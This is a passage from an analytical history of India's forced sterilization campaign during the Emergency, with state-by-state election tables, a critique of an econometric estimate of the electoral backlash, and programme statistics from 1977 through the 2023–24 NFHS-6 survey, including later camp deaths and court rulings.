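| Himachal Pradesh | 5.0 | 51 | 39% | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 3.5 | 27 | 57% | 41 of 42 | 41 |
| West Bengal* | 3.3 | 35 | 29% | 3 of 42 | 4 |
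| Rajasthan | 3.2 | 24 | 31% | 1 of 25 | 18 |
| Bihar | 3.1 | 19 | 23% | 0 of 54 | 30 |
| Karnataka | 3.1 | 29 | 57% | 26 of 28 | 27 |
| Haryana | 2.8 | 38 | 18% | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Punjab | 1.6 | 17 | 35% | 0 of 13 | 12 |
| Orissa | 1.6 | 26 | 38% | 4 of 21 | 20 |
| Gujarat | 1.1 | 22 | 47% | 10 of 26 | 25 |
| Tamil Nadu* | 1.1 | 21 | 22% | 14 of 39 | 20 |
| Assam | 0.5 | 31 | 51% | 10 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
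| Maharashtra | 0.4 | 29 | 47% | 20 of 48 | 39 |
| Kerala* | 0.3 | 18 | 29% | 11 of 20 | 5 |

\* Congress did not contest a substantial number of seats in 1977, so its vote share is not comparable with the others.

The top and bottom of the table fit the theory. Congress won 1 of 136 seats in the top four places. It did much better in Maharashtra and Assam, and in Kerala it won every seat it contested.

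The states in the middle of the table do not fit the pattern of Congress losing more seats where sterilization was more excessive. Bihar and Karnataka had the same excess sterilization, and Karnataka had more operations per voter, but Congress lost all 54 seats in Bihar and won 26 of 28 in Karnataka. Andhra Pradesh had a higher score than Bihar, yet Congress won 41 of its 42 seats. In Punjab, where the score was only 1.6, Congress won no seats.

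In the fourteen states and territories in the table where Congress contested all or nearly all the seats, the correlation between excess sterilization and Congress's 1977 vote is about −0.4. A correlation of −1 would mean that the vote fell exactly in step with rising sterilization, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. With so few states, the result could easily be chance. Without Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, the correlation is about −0.5. If sterilization is measured by operations per 1,000 voters instead, the correlation is close to zero.

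Alliances explain part of the pattern. In Kerala, Congress and its partners, including the Communist Party of India and the Muslim League, divided up the 20 seats and won them all. They might have won the state even after a harsher sterilization campaign. In Tamil Nadu, Congress and its main ally, the AIADMK, won 31 of the 35 seats they contested between them. In Andhra Pradesh the opposition was weak, and Janata won only one seat.

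Karnataka is a weaker counterexample than Congress's seats there suggest. According to Weiner, the party's vote in the state fell 14 points, from 71 per cent in 1971 to 57 per cent in 1977, the same drop that IndiaSpend found across its 376 constituencies nationwide. Congress kept its seats because it started with such a large share of the vote. In Andhra Pradesh, too, Janata won 32 per cent, up from 12 per cent for its member parties in 1971, though some of that gain may have come from other opposition parties rather than from Congress.

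The way officials used force probably mattered more than the number of operations. Uttar Pradesh had fewer operations per voter than Kerala, but the Muzaffarnagar shooting happened there, and Congress lost every seat in the state. Excess sterilization is a slightly better measure than the simple count because it captures how suddenly the campaign grew, but it still counts a man who came for the money the same as a man whom police took from his bed. The survey by Pai Panandiker and colleagues suggests that pressure was normal in the north. According to Sur's summary, 72 per cent of the sterilized people they interviewed had the operation because of government officials, 19 per cent on their own initiative and 9 per cent because of friends or relatives, and nobody mentioned money. The survey covered no southern state, so it allows no comparison with the south.

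Jaffrelot and Anil argue that the regime's control weakened with distance from Delhi, which would explain why similar numbers of operations produced such different results. That also makes the effect of sterilization harder to isolate, because the same northern states would have felt the arrests, demolitions and police most strongly.

### Sur's estimate

Sur tried to measure the damage with difference-in-differences. The study covers every Lok Sabha election from 1962 to 2019 and compares Congress candidates with all other candidates, before the Emergency and after it. In simplified form, the model is

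vote share = β × (Post × Congress) + controls + error,

where Post is 1 for elections from 1977 onwards and 0 before, and Congress is 1 for a Congress candidate and 0 for anyone else. The controls remove fixed differences between parties and between election years, and in fuller versions between states and constituencies. The number β is the extra change in Congress's vote after the Emergency. Sur puts it at −4.4 percentage points, and finds that a Congress candidate's chance of winning fell by about 28 points.

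This comparison covers the Emergency as a whole. To bring in sterilization, Sur adds a third difference, between states with more and less excess sterilization, so that the key term becomes

β × (Post × Congress × S),

where S is the state's excess sterilization. This asks whether Congress fell further behind its rivals in the states with the bigger sterilization drives. Here β is −0.874, so each extra unit of S goes with a further loss of 0.874 points. The average of S in Sur's data is 3.38, and 0.874 × 3.38 gives a loss of about 2.95 points. The chance of winning falls by about 12 points.

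Sur also shows that turnout did not fall after the Emergency, which suggests that former Congress voters switched parties rather than staying at home. In state elections, Congress's vote was also 5 to 22 points lower just after the Emergency than just before it, but anything the Emergency involved could have caused that drop.

The 2.95 points do not isolate the effect of sterilization, because Sur uses S as an indicator of how harsh authoritarian rule was, and the states with high scores also had other reasons to turn against Congress.

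The margin of error is probably too small. Sur clusters the data by constituency, which treats each constituency as a separate piece of evidence. But S is a state figure, so all 85 constituencies in Uttar Pradesh share a single value, and the evidence on coercion comes from about 30 states and territories rather than more than 500 constituencies. The estimate is 0.874, with a standard error of 0.313. If the correct standard error were 0.45, the estimate would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Sur does cluster by state in a separate analysis of trust in politicians.

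Comparing Congress with all other candidates is also difficult because the number of candidates rose. This is partly why, before any controls, Congress's average vote share fell only 1.25 points more than that of other candidates. For example, Congress and one rival might each win 50 per cent of the vote in a constituency. If Congress falls to 40 at the next election while the rival stays on 50 and five independents take 2 per cent each, Congress has lost 10 points, but the average for the other candidates has dropped from 50 to 10. On this measure, Congress has gained 30 points on them. India had 2,439 candidates in 1977 and 4,629 in 1980. Controlling for party removes much of this problem by comparing independents with other independents, but the estimate still depends on how the model handles candidates who had no chance of winning.

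The comparison is also biased in the opposite direction. A vote that Congress loses usually goes to a candidate in the comparison group, so the gap between Congress and that group grows by more than Congress lost.

Sur takes the rise in candidates as a sign that the Emergency produced new opposition parties, which then took votes from Congress. The early figures offer little support for this. The Election Commission listed 34 parties in 1977 and 36 in 1980, while the number of independents rose from 1,224 to 2,826. In 1980, 2,794 of the independents won too few votes to keep their deposits.

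The check for parallel trends is also limited. Sur finds no clear trend in the vote before the Emergency, but the data start in 1962 and the baseline is 1971, so this finding rests on only two general elections, 1962 and 1967.

If the estimate is nonetheless right, excess sterilization of 5.5 in Uttar Pradesh would have cost Congress about 5 points, and 7.9 in Madhya Pradesh about 7. Congress lost to Janata by 43 points in Uttar Pradesh and 25 in Madhya Pradesh. Even if all the lost votes had gone from Janata back to Congress, Congress would have been far behind in both states. On Sur's figures, then, sterilization widened Congress's defeat but did not cause it.

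Sur's figure probably understates the effect in 1977 because it averages four decades of elections, and the anger must have been greatest at the start. The method also misses any harm to Congress that was common to all states, and Weiner noticed that stories of forced operations spread even to areas with no campaign. Malkin's verdict could still be right, but the election results cannot confirm it.

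### The return of Congress in 1980

Mrs Gandhi's party fought the 1980 election as Congress (I), the I standing for Indira. It won 19 million more votes than in 1977, while the votes for everyone else fell by 10 million. It regained the most support where it had fallen furthest, including some of the places that the sterilization campaign had hit hardest. Its share of the vote rose from 30 to 50 per cent in Delhi and from 32 to 47 per cent in Madhya Pradesh. But its share also rose by almost 18 points in both Punjab and Orissa, where excess sterilization had been much lower.

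In some states Congress won its seats in 1980 because Janata had split in two. In Uttar Pradesh the two factions together won 52 per cent of the vote but only 32 of the 85 seats, while Congress won 51 seats with 36 per cent. In Haryana they won 62 per cent of the vote to Congress's 33. Most voters in those states had not returned to Congress, and a united Janata might well have beaten it again.

That argument does not work for Madhya Pradesh, which had the highest excess sterilization of any large state. Congress won 35 of the 40 seats there and more votes than both Janata parties combined. In Karnataka, Congress (I) and a breakaway party, Congress (U), together won 73 per cent of the vote, slightly more than the undivided party had won in 1971.

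By 1980, anger over the sterilization campaign no longer kept Congress out of power, but voters had not necessarily forgiven it. Janata had governed so badly that it fell apart, and someone who still hated what had happened in 1976 could reasonably have decided that it would not happen again.

Sur nevertheless argues that the Emergency did lasting damage to Congress. Sur estimates the effect separately for each general election after the Emergency up to 2019, and finds that Congress's vote share was lower in the high-sterilization states in every one except 1984, when Congress did relatively better in those states than it had in 1971. Congress won 415 seats in 1984 with 48 per cent of the vote, according to Lokniti's *All India Lok Sabha Result 1984*. Sur suggests that the cause was sympathy after the assassination of Mrs Gandhi on 31 October, less than two months before the vote, but concedes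 that the result "needs further investigation".

Sympathy can explain why Congress did so well nationally, but not why it did especially well in the states where its officials had sterilized the most people. If people there still resented the sterilizations, sympathy should have been weaker in those states.

Congress's losses after 1984 have other plausible causes. Scroll.in notes that the Bharatiya Janata Party almost tripled its vote between 1984 and 1991, helped by a campaign to replace a mosque with a Hindu temple. Sur cites research that attributes the decline of dominant parties to the rise of minority groups in politics. Regional parties also hurt Congress. In 1984, even as Congress won its greatest victory, the new Telugu Desam Party took 30 seats in Andhra Pradesh, a state with high excess sterilization that had stayed loyal to Congress in both 1977 and 1980. Sur's model would count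 such losses as damage from the Emergency.

The 1977 defeat may still have weakened Congress in the long run by proving that it could lose and by giving its opponents their first experience of national office. That effect would have come from the defeat as a whole, and could have occurred even if resentment over sterilization faded by the end of the 1970s.

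## Collapse and recovery of the Indian programme, 1977–1990

The Janata Party had attacked forced sterilization throughout the 1977 election campaign, but in office it did not want to give up family planning. It promised to run the programme with volunteers only. Sterilizations fell by 89 per cent in the party's first year in government and took five years to return to their 1975–76 level. By 1986–87 they had reached nearly twice that level, and five out of six patients were women.

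### The Janata policy

On 28 March 1977, a week after the Emergency ended, India's president told parliament that the government would pursue family planning "vigorously as a wholly voluntary programme". *Revision by Janata Party*, from the Indian online teaching project NPTEL, reproduces the full policy statement that followed on 29 June. In it, the government said there was "no room for compulsion, coercion or pressure of any sort", and that it must rule out compulsion "for all times to come". It promised to promote every contraceptive method equally and to let each family choose.

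The government also renamed the programme from family planning to family welfare, to show that it now cared about health, nutrition, schooling and the position of women as well as the number of births. But officials had already merged the programme with maternal and child health services in the late 1960s, according to *Family Welfare Programme* (1988), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the members of parliament who examine government spending.

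Much of the April 1976 policy survived. According to the committee's list of official goals, both governments aimed for a birth rate of 30 per 1,000 people by 1978–79 and 25 by 1983–84. The actual rate was above 33 in both years. As Srinivasan notes, the Janata government also enacted its predecessor's proposal to raise the minimum age of marriage to 18 for women and 21 for men. The law took effect in October 1978, but the committee found ten years later that the authorities had hardly enforced it. A constitutional amendment from the Emergency also stayed in force. It fixed each state's share of seats in parliament by the 1971 census so that no state could gain power by growing faster. The government still expected public employees to set an example by having small families, which was a mild form of the pressure it had just ruled out.

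The ministry still set a figure of 3.99 million sterilizations for 1977–78, more than it had asked for in any year before the Emergency except 1972–73. But it called this a "level of expectation" and did not insist on it.

An NPTEL lecture argues that the new policy gave health workers and administrators the impression that the government no longer thought population growth important, so for several years nobody tried to persuade couples to use family planning. That is plausible, since staff had just spent a year at risk of losing pay if they missed quotas. But the lecture's claim that "virtually nobody went for family planning" is wrong, because 761,000 women had a tubectomy in 1977–78 and enough condoms were distributed for some three million couples.

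From May 1976 the states had to put part of the programme's compensation money into a fund to help people harmed by the operations. It could pay for relief, treatment of complications and surgery to reverse a sterilization, as well as some general costs. Auditors found that by 1984 seven states had spent 17.8 million rupees of it on cars, jeeps, projectors, iron safes and other things the rules did not allow. Maharashtra alone spent 10.5 million on vehicles. When the ministry asked the states for their accounts for 1976–85, none replied, so it could not know how much had reached patients.

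### The fall and the recovery in numbers

The table combines the yearly figures from MOSPI with the sterilization targets that the Public Accounts Committee published, which end in 1985–86.

| Thousands | Sterilization target | All sterilizations | Vasectomies | Tubectomies | IUD insertions | Condom users (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,492 | 2,669 | 1,438 | 1,231 | 607 | 3,527 |
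| 1976–77 | 4,299 | 8,261 | 6,199 | 2,062 | 581 | 3,634 |
| 1977–78 | 3,990 | 949 | 188 | 761 | 326 | 3,175 |
| 1978–79 | 3,965 | 1,484 | 391 | 1,093 | 552 | 3,387 |
| 1979–80 | 3,049 | 1,778 | 473 | 1,305 | 635 | 2,987 |
| 1980–81 | 2,896 | 2,053 | 439 | 1,614 | 628 | 3,718 |
| 1981–82 | 2,896 | 2,792 | 573 | 2,219 | 751 | 4,439 |
| 1982–83 | 4,522 | 3,983 | 585 | 3,398 | 1,097 | 5,765 |
| 1983–84 | 5,900 | 4,532 | 661 | 3,871 | 2,134 | 7,661 |
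| 1984–85 | 5,823 | 4,085 | 550 | 3,535 | 2,562 | 8,505 |
| 1985–86 | 5,560 | 4,902 | 640 | 4,262 | 3,274 | 9,387 |
| 1986–87 | | 5,043 | 809 | 4,234 | 3,935 | 9,825 |
| 1987–88 | | 4,940 | 754 | 4,186 | 4,356 | 11,342 |
| 1988–89 | | 4,678 | 617 | 4,061 | 4,851 | 12,422 |
| 1989–90 | | 4,188 | 342 | 3,846 | 4,942 | 14,159 |

Vasectomies fell by 97 per cent in 1977–78, to their lowest number since 1963, and tubectomies fell by 63 per cent. Srinivasan describes total sterilizations that year as one fifth of the previous year's, but in the official series they are about one ninth.

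M. V. S. Rao, who worked in the department that ran the programme, reported in 1978 that it had carried out 570,000 sterilizations in nine months, against an expected 4 million for the year. If Rao was counting from April 1977, about 380,000 more followed from January to March 1978, twice the earlier monthly rate. The recovery may therefore have started within a year of the election, although staff may also have hurried to report cases before the reporting year ended.

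Rao also found that six southern and western states accounted for about 75 per cent of the operations. According to the Shah Commission, Andhra Pradesh, Kerala, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, which were probably among the six, had carried out 46 per cent of the country's sterilizations in 1975–76 and 29 per cent in 1976–77. The rest of India now carried out about 140,000 in nine months. Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh alone had recorded 1.84 million in 1976–77, up from 240,000 in 1975–76. The programme had nearly stopped in the north, where officials had used the most force.

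### Refusal or operations brought forward

Sterilizations would have fallen in 1977 even without public anger, because police, teachers and ticket inspectors stopped rounding people up. The campaign had also reduced later demand, because officials had already sterilized one partner in some couples who would otherwise have chosen the operation later. Backlash accounts only for the part of the fall that these two effects do not explain.

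Sterilizations fell by 7.31 million between 1976–77 and 1977–78. How much of that fall was due to refusal and operations brought forward, rather than the end of coercion, depends on what counts as a normal year. If 1975–76 was normal, at 2.67 million, the end of coercion accounts for 5.59 million of the fall, leaving 1.72 million, or 24 per cent, for refusal and operations brought forward. But the Emergency covered most of 1975–76. If 1974–75 was normal, at 1.35 million, the remainder is only 0.41 million, or 6 per cent. On either assumption, the end of coercion accounts for at least three quarters of the fall.

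Operations that would otherwise have taken place later could account for much of the remainder. Gulhati counted 104 million couples of childbearing age, of whom 14 per cent had chosen or undergone sterilization by March 1976. In the 1961 census, more than a third of married women had four or more living children. If only couples with four or more children ever considered sterilization, and everyone already sterilized came from that group, about 20 million couples were left. The 8.26 million operations of 1976–77 would have removed about two fifths of them.

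These assumptions exaggerate the effect, because many patients in 1976 had fewer than four children and new couples joined the pool every year. Even so, a pool two fifths smaller would have cut a normal year of 2.67 million operations to about 1.6 million, well above the 0.95 million actually performed. If 1974–75 is taken as the normal year, however, the expected number is 0.8 million and there is no shortfall. The total number of sterilizations therefore cannot show that there was a backlash.

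A better test is to compare 1977 with the slump after the camps of 1972–73, when a large vasectomy drive ended without an Emergency.

| Change in the year after the peak | 1972–73 to 1973–74 | 1976–77 to 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Vasectomies | −85% | −97% |
| Tubectomies | +6% | −63% |
| IUD insertions | +5% | −44% |
| Condom users | +26% | −13% |

Vasectomies fell by 85 per cent in 1973–74 with little sign of public anger, so most of the 97 per cent fall in 1977–78 would have followed the end of the drive anyway. If vasectomies had again fallen by only 85 per cent, doctors would have performed about 950,000 in 1977–78 instead of 188,000. The gap of some 760,000 is a rough upper estimate of the men who refused, because the 1976 campaign relied more on force than the earlier camps had, and men who came only because of threats would all have stopped coming when the threats ended.

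The two slumps differ most in the other three methods, which held steady or grew in 1973–74 but all fell in 1977–78. The end of coercion explains part of the fall in tubectomies, since women had also come under pressure in 1976, and the 1977–78 number was almost the same as in 1974–75. It explains the falls in IUDs and condoms less well.

### Loops, condoms and the pill

Officials in 1976 generally wanted sterilizations and could have forced few people to use condoms, so IUD and condom use is a better guide than the number of vasectomies to whether family planning was discredited.

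IUD insertions fell from 581,000 to 326,000, and condom users from 3.63 million to 3.18 million. The size of each fall seems to depend on how closely the method was tied to the people who had run the campaign. A woman who wanted an IUD had to be examined by a doctor at a government clinic or camp, possibly the same doctor who had sterilized her neighbours. Condoms could be bought in shops. Gulhati notes that by 1976 eleven firms were distributing the government's subsidized brand, Nirodh, through 250,000 retail outlets, and that 7,400 post offices also handled it. Pill users increased from 58,000 to 78,000, too few to affect the overall trend.

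The same pattern would appear if patients had been willing and the staff had stopped trying. Nurses who no longer visited villages would insert fewer IUDs, while shopkeepers would go on selling condoms. Money does not seem to have been the problem. Srinivasan writes that the programme spent as much in 1977–78 as in the year before. This is surprising, because the ministry told the Public Accounts Committee that the programme had overspent by 1.03 billion rupees in 1976–77, almost all of it on payments for sterilization, and those payments must have shrunk with the number of operations. But spending averaged 1.13 billion rupees a year in 1978–80, against 1.02 billion in 1974–78, so the government did not cut the programme's funding, at least before inflation. The official series cannot show whether patients stayed away out of fear or staff made less effort.

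The change in IUD and condom use also depends on the starting year, because the Emergency had already pushed up reported use in 1975–76, when IUD insertions rose by 40 per cent and condom users by about the same. IUD insertions in 1977–78 were 25 per cent lower than in 1974–75, while the number of condom users was 26 per cent higher. Officials had targets for these methods as well, so some of the users recorded before the 1977 fall may never have existed. They also estimated the number of condom users from supply, counting about 72 condoms as one user for a year, whether or not anyone used them.

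IUD insertions passed their 1976–77 level in 1979–80, and condom use did so in 1980–81. Condom use had fallen again in 1979–80, to below its 1977–78 level. A shortage or a lapse in distribution seems a more likely cause than resentment over the Emergency, which is unlikely to have grown in the third year after the Emergency ended.

Condom use had been rising before 1977, so a return to the old level does not by itself show a full recovery. The number of users had grown by about 208,000 a year between 1973–74 and 1976–77. At that pace it would have reached 4.47 million in 1980–81, some 750,000 more than the actual figure. It overtook this trend in 1982–83. The condom programme may therefore have lost up to five years of growth because of the Emergency, a loss that India then made up. This is a national estimate based only on comparison with the earlier trend. If official pressure caused part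 of the rise before 1977, the true loss was smaller.

### The return of targets

Srinivasan sees Mrs Gandhi's return to power in January 1980 as the turning point. Her new government did not revive compulsion, and it kept the name "family welfare". But it again made a lower birth rate a central aim and used that aim to calculate how many people each state should recruit.

In May 1980 a working group of the Planning Commission proposed that India reach a net reproduction rate of 1 by 1996. At that rate a woman has on average one daughter who survives to have children, so each generation replaces the last. The planners estimated that this would require a birth rate of 21 per 1,000 and protection from pregnancy for 60 per cent of couples, up from about 22 per cent at the time. They converted the 60 per cent into yearly targets for each state for sterilizations, IUD insertions, and condom and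 pill users. By the time of the National Health Policy of 1983 the deadline was 2000, and in a review the Planning Commission expected India to reach the goal only between 2006 and 2011.

The sterilization target rose from 2.9 million in 1981–82 to 5.9 million in 1983–84, well above the Emergency target of 4.3 million. Under the Sixth Plan (1980–85), the programme aimed for 22 million operations and recorded 17.4 million. The government responded to this shortfall by spending more, rather than punishing the public as many states had done in 1976. Compensation payments came to 3.09 billion rupees, more than twice the 1.4 billion planned.

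Central government payments still favoured sterilization. From February 1983 the states received 180 rupees for a vasectomy, 200 for a tubectomy and 12 for an IUD. The tubectomy payment was now nearly seventeen times the IUD payment, up from less than four times in 1966. Yet the Janata government had promised in 1977 to promote all methods with equal emphasis, and no later government had openly dropped the voluntary principle.

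The targets again gave staff a reason to invent results. In Uttar Pradesh, staff reported fitting 677,000 women with IUDs between 1981 and 1984, although the state had handed out only 518,000 devices. In five districts of Madhya Pradesh, the auditors found no matching device for 39 per cent of reported insertions. In Manipur, they examined 427 sterilizations and found that in 224 of them the doctor named in the records had not been there that day. When members of the Public Accounts Committee visited health centres in Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh in January 1988, the staff could not tell them how many births or eligible couples their area had.

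False entries therefore account for part of the recovery in the official series, especially for IUDs, whose reported numbers increased almost sevenfold between 1976–77 and 1986–87. Nobody knows how large that part is. The auditors checked only selected districts, and most of the false sterilization entries they found were in one small state. The increase in sterilizations is too large for such entries to explain, unless they were far more common elsewhere.

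### From men to women

Men never came back to the programme in their former numbers. They made up 84 per cent of the people sterilized in 1972–73, 75 per cent in 1976–77 and 16 per cent in 1986–87.

Women had begun to replace men as the majority of those sterilized before the Emergency. Tubectomies had risen in almost every year since the early 1960s, and they outnumbered vasectomies in 1973–74 and 1974–75, after the camps had closed. The 1976 campaign interrupted this trend by targeting men. Without the campaign, women might have become the large majority anyway, though probably more slowly.

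Srinivasan treats the reaction to 1976 as central to the shift from male to female sterilization. Few men would come forward, while more couples wanted to stop having children and temporary methods were hard to get. Women therefore had the operation instead, usually just after giving birth to a third child. Hospitals already had a programme that offered sterilization to new mothers, and it did not require police or village meetings.

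New equipment made it easier to sterilize women in large numbers. In a laparoscopic tubectomy, the surgeon passes a thin viewing instrument through a small cut in the abdomen and uses it to help close the fallopian tubes, so the patient does not need to spend days in hospital. The method spread quickly from about 1982, and tubectomies more than doubled between 1980–81 and 1982–83. The technique's capacity doubled at about the same time as the target nearly doubled, so it is impossible to say which contributed more to the increase.

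Auditors found that some doctors in the revived programme performed far more operations a day than the ministry's guidelines allowed, which contradicts Srinivasan's account that it worked without aggressive campaigns or mass camps. The guidelines allowed a team 30 operations a day at a fully equipped health centre or camp, and 100 at an upgraded one. In Orissa a single doctor performed 337 in a day. In one district of Tamil Nadu one doctor averaged 320 a day, and in two districts the number exceeded 500 on six days. At 500 a day, a surgeon working ten hours without a break would have just over a minute for each woman, so some of the operations may have been fictitious too.

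The haste affected patients' care. In one Tamil Nadu district, a visiting private surgeon sterilized 86 people whom government doctors had judged unfit for the operation. Camps in Andhra Pradesh broke the guidelines by sending women home on the day of surgery, which the auditors thought was part of the reason laparoscopic operations in the state fell by 37 per cent in 1983–84. Across the country, sample surveys in the first half of the 1980s found that between 42 and 61 per cent of people who had accepted a family planning method received no follow-up care.

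Unlike men in 1976, these women did not face arrest or the loss of a ration card, and nothing in the audit suggests that officials took them by force. But the women suffered from the backlash among men, because the Emergency had helped to turn couples away from vasectomy, the simpler operation.

### A long decline?

Srinivasan concludes that the programme "could never be revived fully", especially in the acceptance of vasectomy. This is too pessimistic for sterilization as a whole. The 5.04 million operations in 1986–87 were more than in any other year through 2007–08, when the series ends, except 1976–77. Population growth makes the recovery look slightly stronger than it was. The number of couples of childbearing age rose from about 104 million in 1976 to 130 million in 1987, so sterilizations per couple probably passed their 1975–76 level in 1982–83, a year later than total sterilizations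 did. By 1986–87 there were 39 sterilizations for every 1,000 couples, compared with 26 in 1975–76.

Coercion gained the government very little, even measured by the number of sterilizations. The programme recorded 14.5 million in the five years from 1976–77 to 1980–81, and would have recorded 13.3 million if it had continued at the 1975–76 rate. The difference of 1.2 million is about a fifth of the number by which operations in 1976–77 exceeded the 1975–76 level. The campaign looks more productive when compared with the lower rate of 1974–75, but that comparison assumes that voluntary sterilization would not have grown at all in six years.

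The share of couples protected from pregnancy is a misleading measure of the programme in these years. According to Srinivasan, it fell only from 23.5 per cent in 1977 to 22.3 per cent in 1980, because couples sterilized in 1976 still counted as protected. In Uttar Pradesh the forced operations seem to have had little lasting effect even on this measure. Gulhati's figures put the state's rate at about 11 per cent in March 1976. The campaign then sterilized people equal to about 5 per cent of the state's couples, but in 1980–81 the rate was 10.8 per cent. Older couples had dropped out of the count, and the two sources may treat temporary methods differently, but officials had evidently recruited few new people. Uttar Pradesh also had a weak programme before the Emergency, with spending per couple about a quarter below the national average, so coercion cannot be the only cause.

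The birth rate stalled, at 34.5 per 1,000 people in 1974–75, 33.3 in 1978–79 and 33.8 in the early 1980s, even though the share of couples protected rose from 22.5 per cent in 1977–78 to 32.1 per cent in 1984–85. The Public Accounts Committee said it was at a loss to explain this, but it identified as one likely cause that the programme sterilized people who had nearly finished having children. The average woman who had a tubectomy was 30 and had 3.5 living children. Only 15 per cent of couples aged 15 to 29 had any protection, against 55 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. False reporting probably explains some of the remaining discrepancy. Even without the Emergency, a programme that gave older mothers permanent operations and had little to offer younger ones would have had trouble reducing the birth rate.

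In 1988 the committee complained that officials ran family planning without enthusiasm, "like any other routine programme". It wanted more money, more publicity and more persuasion of couples with two children. By then, at least some members of parliament were willing to ask publicly for a stronger programme.

Only vasectomy went into a long decline, and even it partly recovered in the 1980s. The number of operations passed its 1974–75 level of 612,000 in 1983–84 and reached 809,000 in 1986–87. But the programme had recorded between 0.8 and 2.6 million a year from 1966–67 to 1972–73, with a smaller population and smaller payments. By 1989–90 the number had dropped to 342,000, or 8 per cent of all sterilizations. This second fall began a decade after the Emergency, following years of slow growth, so fresh anger is an unlikely cause. By then surgeons could meet their targets by operating on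 women, and officials had little reason to keep persuading men.

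## Indian family planning from the 1990s to 2026

Vasectomies continued to fall in the 1990s. The programme recorded 809,000 in 1986–87 and 72,000 in 1996–97, when they made up under 2 per cent of all sterilizations. In 1996 the central government gave up national targets, and no government since has run a large campaign aimed at men. But local quotas, payments to recruiters and sterilization camps continued, and nearly all the patients are now women.

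### The end of national targets

The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo influenced India's 1996 decision to drop targets more directly than the backlash against the Emergency did. Congress had lost the election nineteen years before the decision, and Mrs Gandhi's second government had brought targets back in the meantime. At Cairo, governments agreed to put people's health and rights ahead of goals for population size. India called its new policy the "target-free approach", and followed it with a National Population Policy in 2000 that gave priority to reproductive rights.

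Many states kept setting their own targets. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that state and district officials still gave health workers targets for every contraceptive method, according to New Lines Magazine's *India’s Family Planning Still Relies Mainly on Female Sterilization*. In much of the country, officials threatened to dismiss workers who missed their targets or cut their pay, especially over female sterilization. Bihar and Assam had made the same threats in 1976.

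The way the central government funds the programme may encourage sterilization quotas. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Update on Family Planning & Population Control in the country* (2024) explains that the central government approves budgets that states propose based on their own needs. A state that has budgeted for a certain number of operations has a reason to carry them out, so a planning figure can easily become a quota by the time it reaches a village health worker.

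Payments also favour sterilization. Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), local women paid per task instead of a fixed salary, do most of the recruiting. One in Delhi told New Lines that she received 1,000 rupees (about 12 dollars) for bringing in a woman for sterilization, about 6 dollars for an IUD and 1 dollar for an injectable contraceptive. *Mistreatment and Coercion*, a book by the legal aid organization Human Rights Law Network, puts the share of the family planning budget spent on female sterilization at 85 per cent.

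### Araria, Bilaspur and the Supreme Court

On the night of 7 January 2012, one doctor sterilized 53 women in two hours at a government school in Araria district, Bihar. According to Outlook India, his helpers were unqualified, and the school had no running water and no equipment for sterilizing instruments. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the women were fit for surgery. One woman was pregnant and miscarried afterwards.

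Devika Biswas, a health activist from Araria who had witnessed the camp, petitioned the Supreme Court that year through the Human Rights Law Network. Ramakant Rai had brought a case about sterilization abuses in 2003, but the camps continued.

In November 2014, while the court was considering Biswas's petition, women died after operations at four camps in Bilaspur, in the state of Chhattisgarh. Human Rights Law Network counts 18 deaths among 137 patients. New Lines gives eight deaths and 25 women in critical condition, which is probably an early count. One surgeon had operated on 83 women in two hours, or one every 87 seconds. Contaminated drugs or instruments seem a more likely cause than haste alone, because surgeons elsewhere had worked almost as fast without so many deaths.

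Sterilization was normally far less deadly than this. Official figures show 1,434 deaths after tubectomies between 2003 and 2012, and 113 in 2015–16. If surgeons were still performing about four million operations a year in 2015–16, as in 2013–14, about one operation in 35,000 ended in death. The Shah Commission's count of deaths for 1976–77 works out at one in 4,600.

The true rate is probably higher than the official one. Reports for 2009 to 2012 list more than 700 deaths but only 356 cases of complications. Surgery normally causes many more complications than deaths, so staff must have left most complications out of the reports.

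In Devika Biswas v. Union of India in September 2016, the court told the central government to end sterilization camps within three years and to persuade the states to do the same. It also ordered better monitoring, investigation of deaths and failed operations, higher compensation, and compliance with existing medical standards.

Governments have obeyed the ruling only in part. New Lines reports that government health facilities still hold two-week family planning camps every year, at which surgeons operate on dozens of women within hours. A health facility is a better place to operate than a school without water, but the surgeons work at much the same speed.

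On 13 February 2026, more than six years after the court's deadline, about 175 women were sterilized in one day at the Bagh health centre in Dhar district, Madhya Pradesh. Republic World's *‘2 Minutes Per Surgery’* (2026) reports that officials admitted the rules allowed 30. Auditors in the 1980s had found doctors ignoring the same limit.

The women at the Bagh camp, most or all of them from tribal communities, had waited since 8 a.m. for a private surgeon who arrived at 3 p.m. A staff member boasted that he needed only two minutes for each operation, and one patient said hers took five. Afterwards the women lay on the ground in the sun because there were too few beds. The district's chief administrator demanded written explanations from the doctor and a district official, according to ETV Bharat's Hindi report (2026).

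Neither news report suggests that anyone forced these women to come, and many brought small children and relatives. Conditions were bad, but women clearly still wanted the operation.

Sterilization deaths can still cause protests. In September 2026, Lalita Munda, 30, died during a sterilization at a hospital in Margherita, Assam, and tribal student groups demonstrated in the nearby town of Digboi, according to The Sentinel's *Woman Dies During Sterilisation Surgery in Margherita* (2026).

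### What couples use now

The best evidence on contraception comes from the National Family Health Survey, which began in 1992–93, too late to cover the years just after the Emergency. The newest figures are in *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), from the International Institute for Population Sciences (IIPS), which runs the survey for the health ministry. Its staff interviewed 716,397 women across all states except Manipur. The table gives the percentage of married women aged 15 to 49 who relied on each method, including methods their husbands used.

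| | 1992–93 | 1998–99 | 2005–06 | 2015–16 | 2019–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female sterilization | 27.4 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Male sterilization | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Condoms | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 9.5 | not published |
| Pill | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | not published |
| IUD | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | not published |
| Any modern method | 36.5 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
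| Any method | 40.7 | 48.2 | 56.3 | 53.5 | 66.7 | 69.1 |

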